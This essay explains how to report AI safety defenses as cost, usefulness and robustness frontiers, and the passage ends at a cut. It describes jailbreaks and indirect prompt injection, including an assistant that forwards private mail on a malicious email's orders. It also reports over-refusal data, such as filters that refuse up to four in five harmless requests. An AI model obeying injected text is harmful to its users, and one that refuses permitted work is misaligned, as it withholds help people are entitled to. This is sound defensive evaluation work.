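# Reporting AI safety techniques as cost-robustness frontiers instead of single scores

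## Why one score cannot describe a safety technique

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Many add further safeguards around the model. Researchers often report how well the safeguards hold as one number, the share of attacks (attempts to get past the safeguards) that succeeded. That number leaves out what the safeguard costs to run and how often it gets in the way of honest users. It also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. A fuller report shows cost, usefulness and resistance to attack together, using the idea of a frontier from economics and engineering.

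### Attacks and defenses

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get output that the developer has restricted. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as "direct prompting" because the attacker is the person typing. Prompt injection instead exploits the way an application such as an email assistant feeds its designer's instructions and other people's text to the model in a single stream, so that an outsider's text can pass for an instruction. When that text arrives through a web page or a document, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the user, as when an assistant reads a malicious email and forwards private messages to a stranger.

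Specialists disagree about the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy wrongly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. *SoK*, a review of the field by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), classifies a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy. As a result, "attack success" may refer to different events in different papers.

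A defense is any technique meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker. Some defenses change the model itself through further training. Others use a second model to screen inputs or outputs. Providers also monitor accounts and ban users who look malicious. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt through the model and combines the answers, on the theory that a finely tuned attack stops working when a few characters change. Every extra copy requires another run of the model, and NIST warns that the quality of the answers may also drop.

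### Overhead, capability retention and robustness

Robey says a defense should mitigate attacks, avoid needless conservatism, run efficiently, and work with any model, open or closed. Compatibility with a given model is more or less yes-or-no, but the other three requirements come in degrees and correspond to three measures.

Overhead is the extra compute, time or money that a defense adds, relative to a named baseline (usually the same model with no defense). Capability retention is how much of the undefended model's usefulness on legitimate tasks survives. The most visible way to lose usefulness is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is harmless. Robustness is resistance to attack, and the usual gauge of it is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the harmful result:

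ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests, and Jᵢ is 1 if a judge, often another language model, decides that the attack on request i worked, and 0 otherwise.

An attack success rate means little without an attacker budget: what the attacker may spend, in queries, compute, money, expert time or training steps, together with the access allowed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine two models facing the same harmful request. One complies at once, while the other holds out for nine attempts and gives in on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both score 100%, and a tenfold difference in the attacker's effort has vanished. (Plotting success against budget brings it back; such plots are risk-budget curves.)

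Attack success rate needs the other two measures alongside it because a rate of 0% is trivial to get. As Robey points out, a model that never answers anything never helps an attacker. Mia and colleagues ran 16 defenses on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Two of the defenses, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, had an attack success rate of 0% on both of the models tested, but they also refused every harmless prompt.

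Reporting compute as well would not have exposed the problem, because refusing a request takes few tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). On one of the two models, Prompt Guard used about 139 tokens, compared with 2,286 for the undefended system. In a table that showed attack success and tokens but not usefulness, a system that refused every request would rank near the top.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *ASGuard* (2025) compares its own method with circuit breaking, an existing defense, on a Llama 3.1 model. Circuit breaking reduced attack success to 0%, while *ASGuard* reduced it by only 34 points. But circuit breaking scored 30.6 on a companion metric that over-refusal lowers, and *ASGuard* scored 71.8. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) considers safety and usefulness together because it found that the filter Llama Guard leads on safety by sacrificing usefulness.

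### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

Most defenses have an adjustable setting. For example, a filter might give each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, such as homework questions about chemistry. An operating point is one setting together with the cost, usefulness and robustness it yields. One defense can therefore have many operating points, any of which somebody could deploy.

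To compare options, write each one as a vector of quantities to minimize:

x = (x₁, x₂, x₃)

where x₁ is overhead, x₂ is usefulness lost on legitimate tasks and x₃ is the attack success rate under a stated budget. Capability retention is something to maximize, so the vector carries what the defense takes away. Option a dominates option b if it is at least as good on every measure and better on one:

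aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and aⱼ < bⱼ for at least one j

The frontier of a set S of options is the set of options that no other option dominates:

F(S) = {a in S : no b in S dominates a}

Engineers call this the Pareto front. The definition is not specific to AI, and *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* uses it for cancer treatment. F depends on S because a frontier describes only the options that somebody measured, and a new option can remove an old one from it.

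Here is an invented example with three defenses. "Extra refusals" is the additional share of harmless requests that the defense refuses, a proxy for all lost usefulness. Lower is better in every column.

| Defense (invented) | Overhead | Extra refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.4% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 1.5% | 4% |
| C | 30% | 0.5% | 6% |

A dominates C because it costs less, refuses fewer harmless requests and lets fewer attacks through. Nobody who cares about these three quantities has a reason to pick C over A, however they weigh them. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A refuses fewer harmless requests, B costs far less, and they tie on attack success. The frontier therefore consists of A and B.

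A paper that reported only attack success would list 4% for A, 4% for B and 6% for C. This would correctly rank C last, but it would make A and B look interchangeable, even though A adds more than twelve times as much overhead and B wrongly refuses almost four times as many people. The operator of a free chatbot with thin margins would probably prefer B, while a company whose customers pay for dependable answers might well prefer A.

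Applying the definition of dominance to measured data requires a margin of error. In the tests by Mia and colleagues on the model Qwen3.5-4B, the defense Self-Reminder had an attack success rate of 1.01%, refused 4.8% of harmless prompts and took 67 seconds. SafeProbing's figures were 1.00%, 7.6% and 141 seconds. Strictly, neither dominates the other, because SafeProbing's attack success rate is 0.01 percentage points lower. But two successful attacks in 200 prompts give 1.00% and two in 198 give 1.01%, so the whole gap could come from a couple of responses that the judge never scored.

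Even so, dominance can rule out many configurations. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examines how well guards protect models that handle both images and text from attacks that disguise requests by encoding them. Of 16 configurations measured on one model, only four were on the frontier. Attack success among those four ranged from 43% to 89%, and none combined low attack success with low over-refusal. This result is much more useful than the name of a winner because it shows that none of the measured configurations met ordinary requirements.

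### The weights inside a single score

The obvious way to get a winner out of A and B is to add everything up. Take

score = attack success + extra refusals + w × overhead

with all three in percentage points and the lowest score winning. The weight w sets how much a point of overhead matters compared with a point of the other two.

| Defense (invented) | Score at w = 0.01 | Score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
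| A | 4.65 | 6.9 |
| B | 5.52 | 5.7 |
| C | 6.8 | 9.5 |

A beats B at w = 0.01 and loses to it at w = 0.1, although neither defense has changed. The ranking switches at w = 1.1/23, or about 0.048, where 21 points of overhead count the same as one point of refusals. No further experiment on A or B can establish whether that is a fair trade-off, because it depends on what compute and wrongly refused customers cost the deployer. A reader who sees only "A: 4.65, B: 5.52" can't tell that anyone chose a weight. C loses at both settings and would lose to A under any positive weights, so discarding it needed no formula.

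The formula has another weight, which is easier to miss because it equals 1. A percentage point of attack success and a percentage point of refusals count equally, though the first is a share of harmful requests and the second a share of harmless ones. If a service gets a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one, a point of refusals affects a thousand times as many requests as a point of attack success. But one successful attack may do far more damage than one refusal of a harmless request. If refusals are given five times the weight, A wins again at w = 0.1, by 8.5 to 11.7.

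Units also matter, because the effect of a weight depends strongly on how each criterion is scaled (*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, 2026). If A's overhead is written as 0.25 instead of 25, B's is rescaled the same way, and w stays at 0.1, the winner changes from B to A. Reporting only attack success still involves a choice of weights, and a rather extreme one, because it amounts to the same kind of sum with the weights on overhead and refusals set to zero.

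People who build combined scores in other fields have had the same problem. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) first ranked promising research areas with a six-part formula, with weights from 0.25 down to 0.05. It then switched to a frontier on the grounds that nothing in theory or data justified those weights, which it calls "normative rather than learned". The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, says that one figure is easier to interpret than a long list, but that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. Both points also apply to published safety indices.

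A fixed weight also assumes that over-refusal trades off against robustness at the same rate everywhere, and it may not. In *Blind, Not Weak*, tightening the limit on over-refusal from 40% to 35% raised attack success by 17 points, from 49% to 66%, while loosening it from 40% to 80% did not reduce attack success. A deployer at 40% should therefore strongly resist tightening the limit to 35%, but has no reason to loosen it to 80%.

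An operator still has to choose a point on the frontier. In *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), dominance first identifies the efficient options without assuming any preference, and a weighted sum or similar rule then selects one operating point once the operator has fixed a preference. Researchers who publish a single score have already chosen that preference for the operator, often without saying so. Mia and colleagues do report their weights. On Qwen3.5-4B, their equal blend of security, usefulness and efficiency ranks Self-Reminder first, but SafeDecoding ranks first when security is left out.

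NIST recommends evaluating a defense's attributes simultaneously and comparing defenses on a Pareto plot. It acknowledges that this requires more resources, and that when two methods are each better on one axis, neither can be called an improvement on the other. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because the alternative is to claim an improvement that the results don't support.

### Two dangers that a frontier does not remove

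A frontier is only as good as the points on it, and the people who plot them can go wrong in two ways.

A single score can reflect a favorable choice of settings. *Blind, Not Weak* describes a guard reported at one operating point as only a dot. Researchers need to test the guard across a range of settings to tell whether it is badly tuned or has reached a real limit. If they test their own defense at twenty thresholds but a rival only at its default, the rival will fall far from the frontier they draw. That comparison can be unfair even if every point on the plot is accurate.

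The other is a test attacker weaker than the real one. The results that Mia and colleagues report for SmoothLLM on Llama-3.1-8B show how much this can matter. On plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, the undefended model did better than the defended one on all three measures: attack success (2.5% against 8%), over-refusal (8% against 10%) and time (14 seconds against 59). But against nine jailbreak attacks on a separate set of harmful requests, SmoothLLM reduced average attack success from 34% to 20%. Even the 20% is an average over attacks whose success rates ranged from 0% to 60%, and a real attacker would not pick one at random.

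Testing an attack only at its best setting can also miss weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found, for two families of attack, that other settings broke prompts the best single setting had missed. Many tests also use static attacks, which are prepared without regard to the defense. Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defense, can succeed far more often. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defenses with success rates above 90%, after the original papers had reported rates near zero. A frontier drawn from those original numbers would have shown all 12 defenses as nearly unbreakable.

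## Measuring what a defense costs: lessons from efficiency research

Overhead seems the easiest of the three measures to get right, because nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful or play the attacker. A researcher runs the model with and without the defense and records the difference. But overhead can be measured in several units, and a defense that adds little in one can add a lot in another. For example, a filter that waits for a complete answer before releasing it may use very little compute and still spoil a chatbot that normally shows its words as it writes them. People who study the efficiency of AI models have dealt with this problem for years, and safety researchers can learn a lot from them.

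### Training cost, inference cost and their units

Training cost is what a developer pays once, before release, for example to teach a model to refuse certain requests. Inference cost is what an operator pays every time the model answers. Refusal training adds almost nothing at inference, because the model has the same size and speed afterwards. A filter that reads every message is cheap to set up and then costs something on each request. To compare the two, spread the one-time cost over all requests:

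cost per request = F/N + v

F is the one-time cost, N is the number of requests over the defense's lifetime, and v is the extra cost of each request. Suppose (these figures are invented) that refusal training costs $50,000 and adds nothing per request, while a filter costs $2,000 to build and a hundredth of a cent per request to run. The filter is cheaper up to 480 million requests, and the training is cheaper after that. A popular chatbot would exceed that number, but a company's internal assistant probably never would. If the developer has to repeat the training for a new model every few months, even the popular chatbot might not reach 480 million requests between releases.

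Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, measured a trade-off like this for AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Spending more at the start on a search for shorter prompts cut the running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

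Both training and inference have several cost indicators, which is the usual name for the units in which people measure computing cost.

| Cost indicator | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations, usually calculated and not measured | How many operations can run at once, and time spent moving data |
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers inside a model | How often the model uses each of them |
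| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | The size and price of the model that processes it |
| Latency | Seconds until a request is finished | How many requests the machine handles together |
| Throughput | Requests finished per second | How long each user waits |
| Memory | Space that the model and its working data take up | Time and arithmetic |
| Dollars | The bill | Whether usage or prices changed it |

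Latency and throughput are easy to confuse. A machine that processes 100 requests together in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but each user still waits the full second. An operator who runs a monitor overnight on stored conversations cares about throughput. If the same monitor has to approve an answer before the user sees it, latency matters much more.

### When two indicators disagree

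Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, argued that researchers wrongly assume cost indicators such as parameter count, FLOPs and speed rise and fall together. Researchers who believe this will report only one or two of them, and may make a model look efficient by reporting the favorable ones, perhaps without realizing it.

One of their examples is the Vision Transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and processes them in sequence, much as a language model processes words. They compared versions that differ only in patch size:

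| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The parameter and operation columns are both correct, but they rank the four models in exactly opposite orders. The model with the largest patches has the most parameters and uses the fewest operations, 84 times fewer than the model with the smallest patches. Larger patches mean fewer pieces to process (17 instead of 785), which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the layer that reads each patch needs some extra parameters.

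This problem also affects frontiers, because which models are on a frontier depends on the cost indicator used. When Dehghani and colleagues plotted accuracy on a standard image recognition test against parameters or FLOPs, the EfficientNet family of models was on the frontier. When they plotted accuracy against throughput, a different family, the Swin Transformers, did better. This is not very surprising, since EfficientNets were optimized for FLOPs.

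They recommend plotting curves for every available cost indicator and limiting any claim of efficiency to the exact setup tested. They add that the indicators mostly agree within a single family of models, so one may be enough there. If the same holds for defenses, a researcher comparing twenty thresholds of one filter can probably use a single cost axis. Comparing a filter with a retrained model requires more than one.

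Matched comparisons, which hold cost equal and compare everything else, have the same weakness. In one published comparison that matched compute, the standard model had 20 million parameters and the new one had 425 million, which made the comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues also object to the claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one at a fraction of the training cost. Nobody had tuned the old method to reduce its training cost, and with some tuning it might have beaten the new one. The same objection applies when rival defenses are left at their default settings.

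FLOPs call for particular caution because they are so easy to calculate. In *The Framework Tax*, Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) timed a range of models and found that FLOPs predicted their speed poorly. The Funnel Transformer uses 42% fewer operations than BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, for similar accuracy. It also trains 33% faster, but it was slower than BERT at inference.

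The cause is the software framework that runs the model. An ordinary processor hands operations to the graphics chip one after another, and each handover takes a roughly fixed time. When the input is small, the chip finishes each operation and sits idle until the next one arrives. Total time then depends on the number of handovers and hardly at all on the amount of arithmetic. The Funnel Transformer does less arithmetic but has extra layers, so it needs more handovers. For the same reason, doubling the width of BERT's layers left its latency at about 13 milliseconds. A newer chip with 2.75 times the peak speed was slower than its predecessor on single requests.

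The fixed overhead mattered less with large batches, but FLOPs still predicted time poorly because some operations run much more slowly than others. The models and chips in the study are old, so I don't expect its exact figures to hold on a modern serving system.

The mechanism still matters for defenses, because fixed overhead tends to dominate when a small guard model checks one message at a time. A guard with 1% of the main model's FLOPs could easily add more than 1% to the waiting time, and only timing it will show how much it adds.

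### Baselines and traffic

Most papers give overhead as a percentage:

overhead = (cost with the defense − cost of the baseline) / cost of the baseline

A defense's measured overhead depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces two open models for classifying content, reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That total includes the safety reasoning itself. Relative to the same system without it, the overhead was as much as 0.16/0.84, or about 19%.

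The baseline may also contain other defenses. Suppose a model costs 100 units per request, an existing filter costs 20, and a new monitor costs 10. The monitor adds 10% to the cost of the bare model but only 8.3% to the cost of the model with its filter. If the monitor replaces the filter, the total cost falls by 8.3%. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures as the monitor's overhead. Overhead also depends on the size of the model. A filter that costs one unit adds 1% to the cost of a model that costs 100 units and 20% to the cost of one that costs five.

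Overhead also depends on who is using the system. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that content to a slower reasoning model. The overhead of a two-stage design like this is

overhead = (a + p × b) / m

where a is the cost of the first stage, b is the cost of the second, p is the share of messages that reach the second stage, and m is the cost of the undefended model. With invented costs of a = 1, b = 50 and m = 100, the overhead is 2% if one message in fifty reaches the second stage. On a service for biologists, where one in five might, it is 11%.

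Test sets distort this figure because they contain far more harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. If the first stage flagged exactly the harmful prompts in the test by Mia and colleagues (200 of 450), the invented system would have an overhead of 23%. Lowering the first-stage threshold also raises p, so the operating point affects overhead as well as robustness and over-refusal.

Kapoor and colleagues found this distortion in NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels. Developers can give the model the whole book or retrieve only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much on the benchmark, but there the model gets all the questions about a book at once, so it processes the book only once. Readers would ask one question at a time, and then retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much as using the whole book, at roughly equal accuracy.

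### Simple baselines for complex agents

The main experiment in *AI Agents That Matter* used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several teams had published elaborate agents that scored highly on it. LDB runs a model's code and debugs it step by step, LATS explores alternative solutions in a branching search, and Reflexion has the model reflect on its mistakes before trying again. None of their papers presented cost as a main result.

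Kapoor and colleagues ran these agents five times each, alongside some very simple strategies. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping once its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the model's output. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost for all 164 problems |
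|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |

LATS cost 70 times as much as a single call to the same model and scored lower. A single call also dominated Reflexion, and escalation dominated the cheapest version of LDB. The best version of LDB beat warming by a tenth of a point, well within the variation between runs, for 2.6 times the money. The complex agents did not lose everywhere, though. LDB with GPT-3.5 as the debugger costs less than warming and scores higher than a single call, so nothing in the table dominates it. (It drops out if one allows random mixing between two agents, as Kapoor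 and colleagues did.)

These results matter even to a researcher who doesn't care about money. The original papers credited their gains to planning, reflection or debugging, but retrying alone also raises accuracy. Without a retry baseline, nobody can tell how much those methods contributed.

HumanEval is an easy benchmark by current standards, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that elaborate methods might help on harder tasks. Some more recent methods do. *JIT-Agent* (2026) describes a system that adapts the software around a model to each task. On a test of online research, the system scored 4.7 points higher than the best fixed alternative at about half the cost ($0.066 per case against $0.131). Complexity can therefore be worth paying for, but showing when it is requires a plot that includes cheap alternatives.

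### Leaderboards that include cost

The same group then built a public leaderboard around this idea, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 task attempts and about $40,000. The same program ran every agent and logged every model call. They also varied the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent.

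The most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Asking a model to reason for longer produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Scaffolds greatly affected cost. On one web browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within about two points of each other, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

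The frontier changed when the group counted tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks they ran it on, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It used tokens fairly efficiently, but it cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Buyers today need a dollar frontier, though it may be out of date within months. A token frontier stays the same when prices change, but it counts a token from a huge model the same as a token from a tiny one. Publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, as the group recommended in 2024, lets anyone recalculate the costs at current prices.

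List prices alone are not a safe substitute for measured bills. *The Price of Thinking* (Chen et al., 2026) found that in about a third of comparisons between two models, the model with the lower listed token price actually cost more. On simple tasks, the main reason was that some models write far more hidden reasoning than others. List prices would presumably also be misleading for guard models that reason before they decide.

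By late 2026 the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* listed 26,597 attempts. The team had stopped adding new models so it could work on measuring reliability. It had also declared one benchmark solved after a newer model with a better scaffold scored 95.5% under manual grading, at a cost of $87. The best entry using the previous scaffold had scored 51.1% and cost $412. On a science coding benchmark, two entries tied for first place at 9.2%, though one used tools and cost $111.11 while the other used a single plain prompt and cost $1.74.

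How much of such a frontier is noise? Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalyzed the leaderboard's logs for seven of the benchmarks. Of 35 steps from one frontier point to the next more expensive one, 27 had accuracy gains too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose two agents attempt the same n tasks, their results differ on m of them, and the same agent wins all m. If the agents were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur with probability

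p = 2 × (1/2)^m

This is 6.3% for m = 5 and 3.1% for m = 6. At the usual 5% cutoff, the smallest gap that can count as real is therefore 6/n. With 48 tasks that is 12.5 percentage points, and real comparisons usually need more, because each agent wins some tasks that the other loses. In one case a $34 run trailed the $171 leader by 14.6 points, and the data could not establish that the leader was better. (They could not establish that the two were equal either.)

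The same formula applies to two defenses tested on the same 200 harmful prompts. A difference of less than three percentage points in their attack success rates can't pass this test.

Srinivasan and Menzies also recalculated the costs. The typical published figure was right, but some were far off. One run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because the log counted stored text twice. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so a total that miscounts this text can be badly wrong. This error is a particular risk for filters that reread a conversation at every turn. Cost estimates also depended on which tasks were sampled. The hardest tasks cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as medium ones, and an estimate from medium tasks alone was 20% too low.

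Game Arena, a leaderboard run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, also includes cost. Its models play games such as chess and poker against each other. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that 6 of its 39 models were on the frontier, at costs from 0.13 to 27.74 cents a turn. The cheapest of the six, GPT-6 Luna, had the lowest rating of all 39 and was on the frontier only because no model was cheaper. At the expensive end, Gemini 4 Carbon cost almost four times as much as Gemini 4 Argon for 63 more rating points. They warn that the frontier can change between releases because they calculate cost relative to the other models in the pool.

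Arena's *Agent categories and cost* describes a frontier based on price per task in real users' sessions, which avoids an unrealistic traffic mix. By contrast, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, lacks detailed cost tracking for each run.

Price is still a poor guide to quality among newer models. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models plan changes to a company, the most expensive model came fourth, and OpenAI's Sol achieved nearly the same value as OpenAI's Astra (6.5% against 6.8%) for about a sixth of the cost.

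### Applying this to defenses

Much of this applies directly to defenses. A paper on a defense can separately report compute, latency, dollars, token counts and any training the defense requires. It can also name the baseline model, list the other safeguards already running, and give the share of traffic that triggers each stage. This requires no new methods, and most of the numbers are already in the logs.

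Cheap baselines carry over too, and safety has some strong ones. Self-Reminder, which just adds a reminder to the prompt, came first in one of Mia and colleagues' combined rankings. In the OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*

The smaller of OpenAI's two models ties with the larger on one moderation test and slightly beats it on another, although the larger is nominally six times the size. OpenAI says a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can outperform both.

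The plot should also include the undefended model. It has no overhead and no extra refusals, so, like GPT-6 Luna, it will often be on the frontier however poorly it scores on robustness. Including it shows how much each defense improves on having none, and makes readers less likely to assume that every model on the frontier is good.

The analogy fails when attackers adapt to the defense. A HumanEval problem is the same whichever agent attempts it, so if warming matches LDB for less money, that result will hold up apart from noise. But two filters may stop the same share of static attacks, and the cheaper one may do so by recognizing superficial features that a determined attacker would soon change. It would be a mistake to call the more expensive filter wasteful on that evidence. OpenAI's two moderation scores have this limitation, because they measure how well a model sorts existing content,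 not how well it resists people trying to fool it.

For a coding agent, retrying is a cheap way to inflate accuracy, and researchers include it as a baseline to expose weak claims. In security, repeated attempts are instead part of the attacker's budget. An attacker may also be able to raise the defender's costs, for instance by sending many messages that trigger the expensive second stage of a filter.

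A safety frontier is therefore more expensive to measure than an accuracy frontier. The Princeton group could give every agent the same questions and still spent $40,000. For a fair comparison, safety researchers have to adapt the attack to each defense, and possibly to each operating point.

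## Measuring what a defense takes from ordinary use

A researcher can measure a defense's overhead in time or money. Capability retention is harder to measure because it depends on what people ask the model and what counts as a good answer. In a 2026 test, for example, one simple filter left a model's exam scores unchanged but rejected almost half of ordinary chat messages.

### Three ways to lose usefulness

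Suppose a grader gives the response to each legitimate request a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), and let U be the average. Then

retention = U with the defense / U without it

If refusals and wrong answers score 0, U is a product of three factors:

U = (1 − r) × c × h

Here r is the share of requests that the model refuses, c is the share of its remaining answers that are correct, and h is the average helpfulness of the correct ones. A defense can damage any of the three. In this invented example, each defense damages a different one:

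| System (invented) | Refused | Correct when answered | Helpfulness of correct answers | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 80% | 0.90 | 100% |
| D | 40% | 80% | 0.90 | 60% |
| E | 0% | 48% | 0.90 | 60% |
| F | 0% | 80% | 0.54 | 60% |

E and F would get perfect marks on an over-refusal test, and D and F would get perfect marks on an accuracy test that skips refused questions. D's accuracy might even appear to improve if it refused the hardest questions. Detecting what F does would require grading the quality of the answers.

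Some researchers report a difference instead of a ratio. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, subtract the undefended model's score from the defended model's. The choice matters when the undefended models' scores differ. A drop from 81% to 62% and a drop from 31% to 9% are both about 20 points, but the first model keeps 77% of its accuracy and the second keeps 29%.

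Vaguer answers are the hardest loss to measure, because open-ended questions have no answer key. Xu and colleagues warn that a defense can count as robust if it always produces safe but uninformative text.

### Eleven defenses, three kinds of cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defenses on six small open models. They measured three things:

- **Task performance**, on three of the models: accuracy on GSM8K (school math problems), IFEval (following instructions) and the health, law and math parts of MMLU-Pro (a difficult multiple-choice exam).
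- **Over-refusal**: how often the model refused ordinary messages from Open Assistant, a public collection of chats, and harmless prompts from XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words.
- **Inference cost**: tokens, seconds and energy.

They also recorded how often each system answered harmful questions. But they asked those questions without any jailbreak, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to attack.

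They sorted the defenses into four families. PPL, the only rule-based check, blocks text that a language model finds improbable. LlamaGuard and Self-Exam inspect the answer before the user sees it. Six defenses work on the input side, by adding instructions or examples, rewording the request, or having a model consider the user's intention first. SmoothLLM and Retokenization alter the text of the prompt. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

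| Defense | Harmful questions answered | GSM8K accuracy | Health accuracy | Chat messages refused | XSTest prompts refused | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 80% | 49% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 8.0 |
| PPL | 14.0% | 80% | 49% | 43.3% | 18.4% | 8.9 |
| LlamaGuard | 14.0% | 80% | 15% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 8.2 |
| Self-Exam | 14.0% | 80% | 48% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 8.2 |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 50% | 11% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 8.1 |
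| Intention Analysis | 9.0% | 30% | 10% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 7.2 |
| PriorityGoal | 18.6% | 2% | 7% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 7.9 |
| ICD | 15.6% | 78% | 48% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 18.5% | 75% | 48% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 8.6 |
| Self-Paraphrase | 19.1% | 65% | 29% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 9.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 72% | 48% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 46.7 |
| Retokenization | 18.5% | 68% | 30% | 13.0% | 16.1% | 7.8 |

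SmoothLLM added by far the most overhead. It took about six times as long as the undefended model, and on Llama 3.1 it raised the average output from 504 tokens to 3,016. Retokenization, a defense from the same family, added no time, but with it the six models refused between 11% and 40% of chat messages.

Input-side defenses had the worst accuracy results. Intention Analysis reduced Mistral's GSM8K score from 55% to 1%. PriorityGoal refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model did but got almost every math problem wrong, like defense E in the invented table. ICD, which is also an input-side defense, changed very little. A defense's family is therefore only a rough guide, and a developer would need to test the particular defense.

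LlamaGuard, one of the two output checkers, did well on refusals and GSM8K, but it reduced health accuracy by 28 to 38 points on all three models, and law accuracy by 15 to 22 points. It may have blocked answers that looked like medical or legal advice, but Zhang and colleagues don't separate refusals from wrong answers in these scores.

Self-Defend and PPL were the worst on over-refusal. Self-Defend blocked nearly all the harmful questions, but on Mistral it refused 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 68% of the chat messages. PPL refused between 43% and 45% of chat messages on every model, while the undefended models refused less than 3%, and it blocked hardly any more of the harmful questions than they did.

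Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend rule-based defenses such as PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and cost little. Their own chat results are a strong argument against this. A general-purpose assistant that refuses two messages in five is not much use, however well it does on exams. (In fairness to PPL, its purpose is to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks add to prompts, and the test contained none.)

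Two problems in the data limit what anyone can conclude about the other defenses. The study has a column for partial refusals, which could have captured some of the vagueness. For example, one model answered a joke question about why black beans should never be president with a passage about the 15th Amendment. But the column seems to include full refusals for some models and not for others, so only the full refusals are comparable. The published chat percentages also fit a sample of about 254 messages much better than the 1,000 that the paper describes. The smaller sample hardly matters for PPL, but it makes the gap between 1.6% and 3.2% in the table about four messages.

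### An earlier study with different answers

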